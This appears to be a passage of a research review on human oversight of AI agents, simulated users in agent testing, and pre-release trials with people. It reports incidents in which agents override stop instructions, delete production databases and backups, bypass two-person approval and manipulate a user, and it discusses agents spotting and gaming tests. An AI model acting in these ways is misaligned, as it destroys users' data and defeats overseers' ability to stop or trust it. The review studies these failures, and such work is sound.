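| During interaction | Agent goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 114 | 38 |
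| When something is wrong | No time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| When something is wrong | Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 25 | 17 |
| When something is wrong | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavior drifts from its purpose | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Old permissions extend to new uses | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependence | 49 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues argue mainly that what a person can know, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent allowed only to report back would have produced a list, which the journalist could have ignored. The people who deploy an agent choose what it is allowed to do, so a better model won't necessarily prevent the problem.

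How often a person checks on an agent matters because even a small chance of a destructive action at each step adds up over a long task. A person can refuse a destructive action if the agent asks before each one, but if it reports only at the end, they find out after the damage is done.

The incidents fit this claim but can't fully test it, because nobody ran the same model on the same task at both levels of autonomy. Most high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so they involve different products as well as more autonomy. Wang and colleagues developed their 12 categories mainly from low-autonomy cases, so the appearance of all 12 at both levels is weaker evidence than it may seem.

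### Bing and Replit

In February 2023, a journalist spent two hours talking to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him and insisted that he didn't love his wife. He repeatedly tried to return to ordinary searches, but the chatbot kept changing the subject back. It had little autonomy, since it produced one reply at a time and he read each one. He knew immediately that something was wrong, he could close the window, and the chatbot had changed nothing outside the conversation. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of sessions.

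The Replit incident of July 2025 left the user with far fewer options. A company founder using Replit's coding agent had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the production database, which the company's live service used. It then reported that it had done this "without permission". The founder found out only after the deletion was complete, when it was too late to stop the agent and an apology or a better reply from it would not restore the data.

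A typed freeze is only an instruction, which the agent may not follow. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would have been a firmer limit. People may be unable to undo a deletion if the agent also deletes the backups. In another case from the catalogue, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds.

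People who only encounter an agent, or are affected by one they never encounter, have the least control. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed a member from a waitlist and couldn't restore their place. The member had no dealings with the agent or its user, so they had no way to refuse.

### Counts without rates

Nobody can calculate from these records how often agents fail, because the records don't count the times people used agents without trouble. The catalogue contains 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. If, for illustration, these came from 10 billion low-autonomy uses and 100 million high-autonomy uses, high-autonomy use would be about 53 times as likely to lead to a reported incident, even though it accounts for fewer of them.

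The failure counts are unreliable too. Journalists are more likely to report a severe or strange failure in a well-known product than one that a company quietly fixes. Wang and colleagues also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the catalogue, which suggests the search missed about 230. The records rarely show whether the agent had to ask for approval or how many actions it took after the last human input. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but the researchers draw no conclusions about how often it does.

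### Why approval steps fail

An obvious safeguard is to make an agent ask before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9%. But at ten seconds per check, that supervisor would spend almost three hours to find each dangerous request, and many people would stop looking closely long before then.

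Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would block dangerous commands when asked for permission. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check (Anthropic's "auto mode") blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

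Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, and they might have been more careful with their own work. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

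Even attentive people may lack the information they need to review an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 105 of them to failures of user review. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead without review. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Haste makes this worse. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

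Knowing about the risks of coding agents doesn't seem to make developers review the agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were nearly as likely as the others to often approve actions without close review (61% against 67%).

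An agent may also get around an approval step. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited the access rights of the engineer who had asked it to fix a bug. This let it bypass the usual two-person approval for changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### Errors that people catch

People sometimes find errors that automated checks miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed all the provided checks. Participants repaired 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%.

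The 43 misses are still worrying, because participants were confident in their work in 34 of them. Attention also seemed to fade quickly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The evidence for fading is weaker here than in Anthropic's larger test, because the 1 of 11 figure comes from six people and, across the experiment as a whole, a visible failure didn't improve later detection.

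Skill and time mattered more clearly. Advanced programmers repaired 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

People also do better when they understand what the request is about. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. Users can compare a plan with what they want, while judging a single command may require technical knowledge or context they don't have. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Much of this intervention resembles the way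 chat users correct a misunderstanding.

People can keep supervising an agent after they stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users auto-approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of Claude's turns to about 9%. Experienced users may have learned when to step in. They may also interrupt more because they no longer have an approval request to refuse.

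Developers do some of their supervision before the agent starts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that they set limits in advance and plan with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points to several systems designed for this kind of collaboration, including Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, and reports that in studies of these systems, agents performed better with a person involved than on their own.

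Noticing an agent's error is of limited use without a working way to stop the agent. In another incident described by Wang and colleagues, an alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent begin deleting her email and repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop. It carried on until she reached her computer and shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

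## Whether a simulated user can stand in for a real one

Developers change their agents far more often than they can recruit people to try them, so many tests use a simulated user instead. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, is useful for checking how well this works because two research groups have repeated its tasks with people as the customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe their study in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, and Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) describe theirs in *Lost in Simulation*.

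### How τ-bench works

The test has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In one shop task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

A language model receives these instructions and plays the customer, with a prompt to reveal information gradually and not invent any. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that the model ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal, so it can never play a customer who decides they don't want the thermostat after all.

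The agent sees the conversation but not the customer's instructions. It has the shop's rules and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the shop's database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained any facts the customer was supposed to ask for. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

### The same tasks with people

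Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer, with three people on each of the 165 tasks. They all dealt with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. The researchers then reran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

The simulated customers differed from people in how they wrote, gave information, handled uncertainty and reacted when things went wrong. The table compares human customers with customers played by GPT-4o.

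| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to supply more information early. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and one participant typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. When the agent looked up the wrong booking in an airline task, a participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and asked for help finding the right one.

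Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents. That is plausible, but they didn't change one behaviour at a time to see which raises the success rate. They also counted behaviours by matching words across all of a customer's messages, so their measure of reactions to errors includes messages that had nothing to do with an error.

Some of the gap may come from participants making mistakes while playing the customer. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was to blame for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, while the agent was to blame for 24.5% and 48.9%. Real customers also forget things and misunderstand questions, so some of these failures belong in a realistic test. But a participant can also misread the instructions for their role,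 which a customer exchanging their own thermostat wouldn't have. The agent might therefore do somewhat better with real customers than the 63.6% suggests.

### A score for similarity

To compare the 31 models, Zhou and colleagues built an index that averages six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four cover the kinds of behaviour above. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with real people, and the sixth how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

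Each behaviour score averages several measures. If a measure has the value *M* for the model and *H* for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Equal rates would score 100.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall index score of the models, 76.0. The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. Better general-purpose models were not reliably better at playing customers. The average also combines very different scores, such as GPT-4o's 31.5 for writing style and 84.4 for how it gave information.

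### When the customer and the program disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated it in several other ways. Their answers had little relation to the result of the automatic check. They called 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successes, and 33% of those that passed failures or partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency and overall performance were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

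τ-bench's check misses things that customers care about, but customers aren't always better judges. They can't see the database, so someone may leave satisfied after the agent has exchanged the wrong item. An agent can also pass by correctly refusing a request that the shop's rules forbid, which a customer may not regard as a success. Some of τ-bench's tasks and expected answers also have known faults. A shop needs both measures if it wants to know whether its agent follows the rules and whether customers will come back.

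Having a language model fill in the questionnaire doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than participants did for being human-like, on a question with only three possible answers. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

### Calibration error

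Two success rates can have similar averages and still disagree about which tasks are difficult. Calibration error measures this disagreement. A tester divides the tasks into levels of difficulty, finds the gap between the success rates with simulated users and with people at each level, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*s*ᵢ(simulated) − *s*ᵢ(people)|

Here *s*ᵢ is the success rate at level *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of the conversations at that level.

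Suppose an agent is tested on two equally large groups of tasks. With simulated users, it succeeds on 0% of the first group and 60% of the second. With real people, it succeeds on 30% and 40%. The gaps are 30 and 20 points, so the calibration error is their average, 25 points. Yet the overall success rates are 30% and 35%, only 5 points apart, because the simulation underestimates success on the first group and overestimates it on the second.

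Seshadri and colleagues found something similar when they tested 18 of the shop tasks with people. They had first run the tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With people in the United States as customers, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages differ by about 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1.

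Some calibration error is noise. Zhou and colleagues, who used a different agent and more tasks, found an error of 8.1 points even between groups of people. Among the models they reported in detail, the error with simulated customers ranged from 9.6 points for GPT-4o to 22.0 for a model trained to write like a person. By this one measure, GPT-4o was nearly as good a substitute as a second group of participants.

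An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone comparing two agents tested with different simulated customers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the agents.

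### Are hard tasks easier with people?

Seshadri and colleagues report that tests with simulated users underestimate an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded with 39.0% of them.

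The finding about the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to measure simulated success. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20% with simulated users, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8 to the fifth power). The task then counts as having a 0% success rate, although another five runs would probably include a success. This is regression to the mean, in which results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

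As a rough estimate, if the true success rates with simulated users were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks that failed all five runs would have a true average of 1/7, or about 14%, which would explain 14 of the 31 points. Tasks that succeeded in three of five runs would have a true average of 4/7, or about 57%, which would explain only 3 of the 21 points by which the simulation overestimated success. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is therefore more convincing, although each level contains only three tasks. Running the simulation again on the same 18 tasks would give a fairer comparison.

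### Users whom the simulation fits less well

The fit also varied between groups of users. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the White participants' tasks and 39.4% of the Black participants' tasks. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the White participants and 20.3 for the Black participants.

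The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 of the older participants spoke the vernacular. The overall gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Because race and dialect were correlated in their sample, they can't tell how much of the gap comes from the way people wrote. More than half of the vernacular speakers' calibration error reflects their lower success rate, which was 10.6 points below the simulated average.

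Among adults under 35 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, calibration errors ranged from 15.6 to 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for young Americans who speak standard American English. With only about 40 people per group, differences of this size could be due to chance. The result for dialects is more worrying, because a developer who tested only with simulated customers would have seen a single success rate and no sign that the agent served some people much worse than others.

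### Simulated patients

In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, Bean and colleagues also simulated participants. They gave a language model the same scenarios and questions as the human participants and told it to consult one of the three chatbots before answering. They ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, while people using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time. The simulated patients' results also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing a course of action, people did only 2 to 3 points better on average. For naming conditions, the results showed no relationship, although ten scenarios per chatbot are too few to rule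 out a moderate one.

One reason may be that the simulated patients were too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, so a tester learns little more from ten such conversations than from one. The model playing the patient probably also had enough medical knowledge to mention the important symptoms and recognize a good suggestion, the two steps people had the most trouble with.

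### Customers who lose interest

Participants in all of these studies were acting. Chen instead compares simulated customers with people deciding whether to spend their own money. The data are 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. Chen took real chats, cut them off at three points and had a language model write the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

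Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance and 21.9% showed the customer considering the purchase. Of the simulated messages, 13.5% expressed resistance and 40.1% showed consideration. The simulated messages overstated interest by an average of 0.40 steps when the real customer didn't buy, but by only 0.09 when the customer did. Chen calls this a "disengagement deficit", meaning that simulated customers stay interested when real ones would leave.

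Some of the difference between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with a perfect simulation. Suppose that at a certain point in the chat, half of all customers say "not now" and leave, while the other half ask about the price and buy. A perfect simulated customer would also give each reply half the time, because it has no information about what the real customer went on to do. It would therefore look too keen in half of the chats that ended without a sale, and too reluctant in half of those that ended with one.

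Chen's other results are harder to explain away. The simulation made even buyers slightly too keen, whereas one that was right on average would have made them too reluctant. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A company that used these simulated customers to choose a sales technique would probably overrate pitching.

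### Asking for more realistic behaviour

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulated user to act more like a person, and Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini as the customer. They gave it a new prompt with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
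|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Similarity index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back a little more information, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion than before, although the prompt had asked for more emotion. Overall, it resembled people less. The test used one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might work.

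Other attempts had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly, calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but got worse for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city from each country improved calibration for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels after each new set of simulated runs. With the less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, some presumably by chance.

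Chen told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. This cut the average error to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, because the simulated customers were now too reluctant in chats where the real customer bought. Chen takes this as evidence that prompting can't fix the problem. But a simulated customer that is right on average and can't predict whether the real customer will buy would show the same pattern of errors, so the prompt may have worked better than Chen thinks.

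### Finding the cause of a gap

When an agent fails with people but not with a simulated user, a tester needs to know whether people are doing something that matters or the simulation is just poor. Chen's method of cutting off a real conversation helps because the person and the simulated user then respond to the same history. In separate conversations, a small early difference can make the two diverge, making it hard to tell which message caused the failure.

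The tester can then add one human behaviour to the simulation and see whether the failure returns. In the Oxford trial, for example, people often left symptoms out of their first message, so a tester could remove the same symptoms from the simulated patients' first messages. If the chatbots then missed the right condition about as often as they did with people, the missing symptoms would be enough to explain that part of the problem. If they still did better, the tester would need to look for another cause, perhaps in how people answer follow-up questions. Editing the messages directly is safer than prompting the model to be forgetful, since Zhou and colleagues' new prompt changed several behaviours unintentionally.

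### The case for simulated users

Simulated users are quick and cheap, and the same one can try every version of a system. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that they can also be accurate enough to be useful. Its dataset contains 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from one of nine language models with a mathematics problem or a piece of writing. A conversation with a person took over 20 minutes and cost $5.33 for mathematics and $6.50 for writing, while a simulated one cost about 10 cents.

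At first, the simulated users were a poor match for real ones. In the mathematics conversations, they wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote about 16. The researchers then gave each simulated user a profile of a real participant, with details such as how long that person's messages were and how often they asked for clarification. With the best profile, the simulated users' messages averaged 24 words.

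The profiles also made the simulated conversations better predictors of how people would rate the models. Dou and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. GPT-4o rated the simulated conversations, and even when it rated the real ones, its correlations with people's ratings were only 0.83 and 0.89. The simulated users therefore account for only part of the remaining disagreement.

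The researchers had extracted the profiles from the same conversations they wanted the simulation to match. A developer with a new product has no such conversations. The models also varied a lot in quality. For writing, people rated all but two weak models similarly, and it is easier to spot a weak model than to rank several good ones.

A single live user is not a reliable test either. In 34 cases, two participants worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model, and in about a third of these pairs only one participant reached the right answer. Simulated users let a developer hold the user's habits constant, and Dou and colleagues then tested 18 models with the same set of profiles.

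A simulation can also exaggerate success and still rank systems correctly, as long as it exaggerates about equally for all of them. It may rank them wrongly if it hides a weakness that only some of them have. Imagine one agent that asks good questions and another that never asks any. With people, who leave things out, the first might succeed 65% of the time and the second 50%. With simulated customers who volunteer everything, those rates might be 75% and 78%, which would put the worse agent first. Neither τ-bench study can show how often this happens, since each had people use only one agent. Even in cooperative games, where tests with artificial partners usually identified the right winner, they often gave the wrong size for its lead.

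### Training on human conversations

Most simulated users are assistants told to act like a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that assistants are badly suited to this because their training rewards complete, helpful and well-organized messages. They instead trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It learned to write the user's messages, instead of the assistant's replies as in ordinary training, from a short description of what the user wanted. It also learned when to end the conversation, which assistants playing users rarely do.

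UserLM-8b was closer to people on most of the researchers' measures. It varied its wording about as much as people do and was harder to divert to a different task. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on 65 coding and mathematics tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did.

Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to the truth. UserLM-8b also added demands to the task in 43.8% of cases. Some were harmless, such as an example of the expected output, but others made the task harder, such as a ban on two standard functions. Real users add demands too, but the researchers don't show that they do so as often as UserLM-8b.

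In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the similarity index, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which the researchers attributed to the model's difficulty in following complicated instructions. None of the three other specially trained models they tested closed the gap either. A model trained on general chat may need more training before it can play a customer with an order number and a fallback plan. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes newer methods that train simulated users to keep to a goal or a persona, or to match the replies of real users.

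### Tests of the tests

A simulated user can sound convincing and still be useless for testing. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured only how human simulated users' messages seem, not whether the conversation succeeded. Simulated users that sounded realistic could still differ from people in how varied their vocabulary was. The scores, and sometimes the ranking of similar models, also depended on which language model did the judging.

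A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), tested such measures in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately breaking a simulated user in ten ways and checking whether the broken versions scored lower. One version approved work that didn't function, another pursued a different goal, and another excused the mistakes of one particular agent. Two sets of measures, including SimulatorArena's, each detected six of the ten faults, and a third set detected five. The behaviour part of the similarity index from the τ-bench study detected none, but its designers meant it for customer service, and this test used sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games.

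All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Errors could also cancel out. The normal simulated user talked longer than real people, so a version that stopped too early looked more realistic on some measures of overall behaviour.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own measures, which detected all ten faults. They designed these measures in response to the failures of the existing ones, so the measures still need to be tested on faults that someone else devises. They also used them to evaluate six simulated users on 351 real sessions. SimulatorArena's simulated user came closest to ranking agents as real users' reactions did, while the team's own most resembled real users. The best simulated user for choosing between two agents may therefore not be the best for finding out how customers will behave.

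### Agents that may notice the difference

An agent could also behave differently if it recognized a simulated user and suspected a test, and simulated users' messages can contain clues. Naous and colleagues ran opening messages from real and simulated users through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Its average estimate of the chance that a person had written them was about 90% for real users, 80% for UserLM-8b and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user.

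A specialized detector can tell simulated users from real ones, but none of these studies tested whether an agent does, or whether it would act on the suspicion. A researcher could test this by giving an agent the same requests in real people's wording and in a simulated user's wording, with the facts held constant, and comparing what it does. If the agent followed the shop's rules more carefully with the simulated wording, its test results would be too good for a reason unrelated to how cooperative the customers were.

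## Trials with recruited people before release

To find out whether simulated users behave like real ones, a developer has to recruit some people and compare. Some researchers want developers to go further and run trials with people before they release certain systems. The case for this has three premises:

1. What a system achieves depends on how people behave when they use it.
2. No automated test reproduces that behaviour well enough.
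3. The resulting errors matter enough to justify the cost of a trial.

All three hold for some systems and fail for others, so the argument supports trials before some releases but not before every one.

### Objections to the premises

Trials are necessary because the share of a model's benchmark score that is lost when people use it varies too much for a developer to subtract a fixed amount. In ChatBench, most of GPT-4o's lead over a smaller model disappeared when people used the models. Two mathematics tutors that both coached students instead of giving answers had very different results in Sierra Leone and Tennessee. The loss may be steady within one narrow use, such as a single company's booking assistant, but the company would need at least one trial to measure it.

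Developers mostly need to choose between versions, and simulated users often pick the same winner as people do. This is the best argument that automated tests are enough. But a simulation can hide a weakness that only one version has, and it is a poor guide to how large an effect is or which users fare worse. Nobody knows whether a simulation is accurate for a new kind of product until people have tried the product. After that, a simulation that matches the results from people could reasonably cover minor updates.

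The errors may matter less because a company can often fix them after release. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update within days. A researcher who helped run a biology trial described below accepts this reasoning in a METR essay (2026) for models that stay on a company's own servers, if misuse is unlikely before the fix. The reasoning fails for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. It also fails where a single error can injure someone, or where harm builds up too slowly for anyone to notice in time.

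### Choosing participants, comparisons and outcomes

A trial should recruit people like those who will use the system. Doctors would be the wrong people to test a chatbot for patients, because they know which symptoms to mention. How much practice participants get also matters. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* deciding in advance how much training participants get, which extra tools they have and whether they can use the system repeatedly, and varying these where possible.

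The control group should have whatever people would use if the system did not exist, such as the search engines and health websites in the Oxford medical trial. A company deciding whether to replace an old version should instead compare users of the old version with users of the new one.

Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any results, or they may be tempted to pick whichever measure came out well. The outcome should usually be something participants did or learned rather than how much they liked the system, since people often like a system that serves them badly. If the scorers don't know which participants had AI, their expectations can't affect the scores.

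Vaccaro and colleagues call for comparing at least three sets of results: people alone, the system alone, and people with the system. In the Oxford trial, researchers needed the group without a chatbot to learn that people named relevant conditions more often with ordinary web searches than with a chatbot. If they hadn't also tested the chatbots alone, they might have blamed the chatbots' medical knowledge. Testing the system alone requires no participants, so it adds little to the cost.

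For tests of dangerous abilities, Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio instead of a difference:

*U* = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

A rise in the success rate from 2% to 10% and a rise from 16% to 80% both give *U* = 5, though the first adds 8 percentage points and the second adds 64. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. That conclusion seems premature for a small trial, where a single lucky success in the AI group would also make the ratio infinite.

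Researchers can't ethically ask people to carry out a real attack, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on one such task predict results on others, with *R*² above 0.25 as an example threshold. At that threshold, a task could leave three-quarters of the variation in results on the others unexplained, so a reassuring result would be only modest evidence about a real attack.

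### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 45% of people succeed without AI and 55% succeed with it. A small trial could easily miss this difference or even point the wrong way. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the bracket is 0.495 and the squared difference is 0.01, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390.

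| Success rates to tell apart | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 80% | 390 |
| 50% and 45% | 80% | 1,560 |
| 55% and 45% | 95% | 640 |
| 25% and 5% | 95% | 76 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the difference squared. The last two rows use 95% power, which replaces 0.84 with 1.64 in the formula. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this power for safety trials because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than raising a false alarm. A trial that only has to rule out a fivefold increase can be quite small, although the formula is less accurate when successes are rare.

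Several tasks done by one participant provide less information than the same number done by different people, because someone who does well on one task tends to do well on the next. If each person did five tasks and the correlation between any two of their results was 0.3, the trial in the first row would need about 170 people per arm, compared with 78 if the results were uncorrelated.

A trial needs far more people to compare uplift between two kinds of user than to measure uplift overall. If AI helps younger people by 10 points more than older people, a trial needs about 3,100 participants in total to detect this with 80% power, four times as many as it needs to detect a 10-point effect overall. Few trials are that large, so most can't show whether a system works much better for some people than for others.

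### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology has become an important test of these methods because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could give untrained people dangerous skills. By early 2025, models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do practical work. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Everyone had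 four hours of training in using AI before assignment, then worked without human guidance. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group each person was in.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but one more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters.

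Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Measures of partial progress were more favorable to AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

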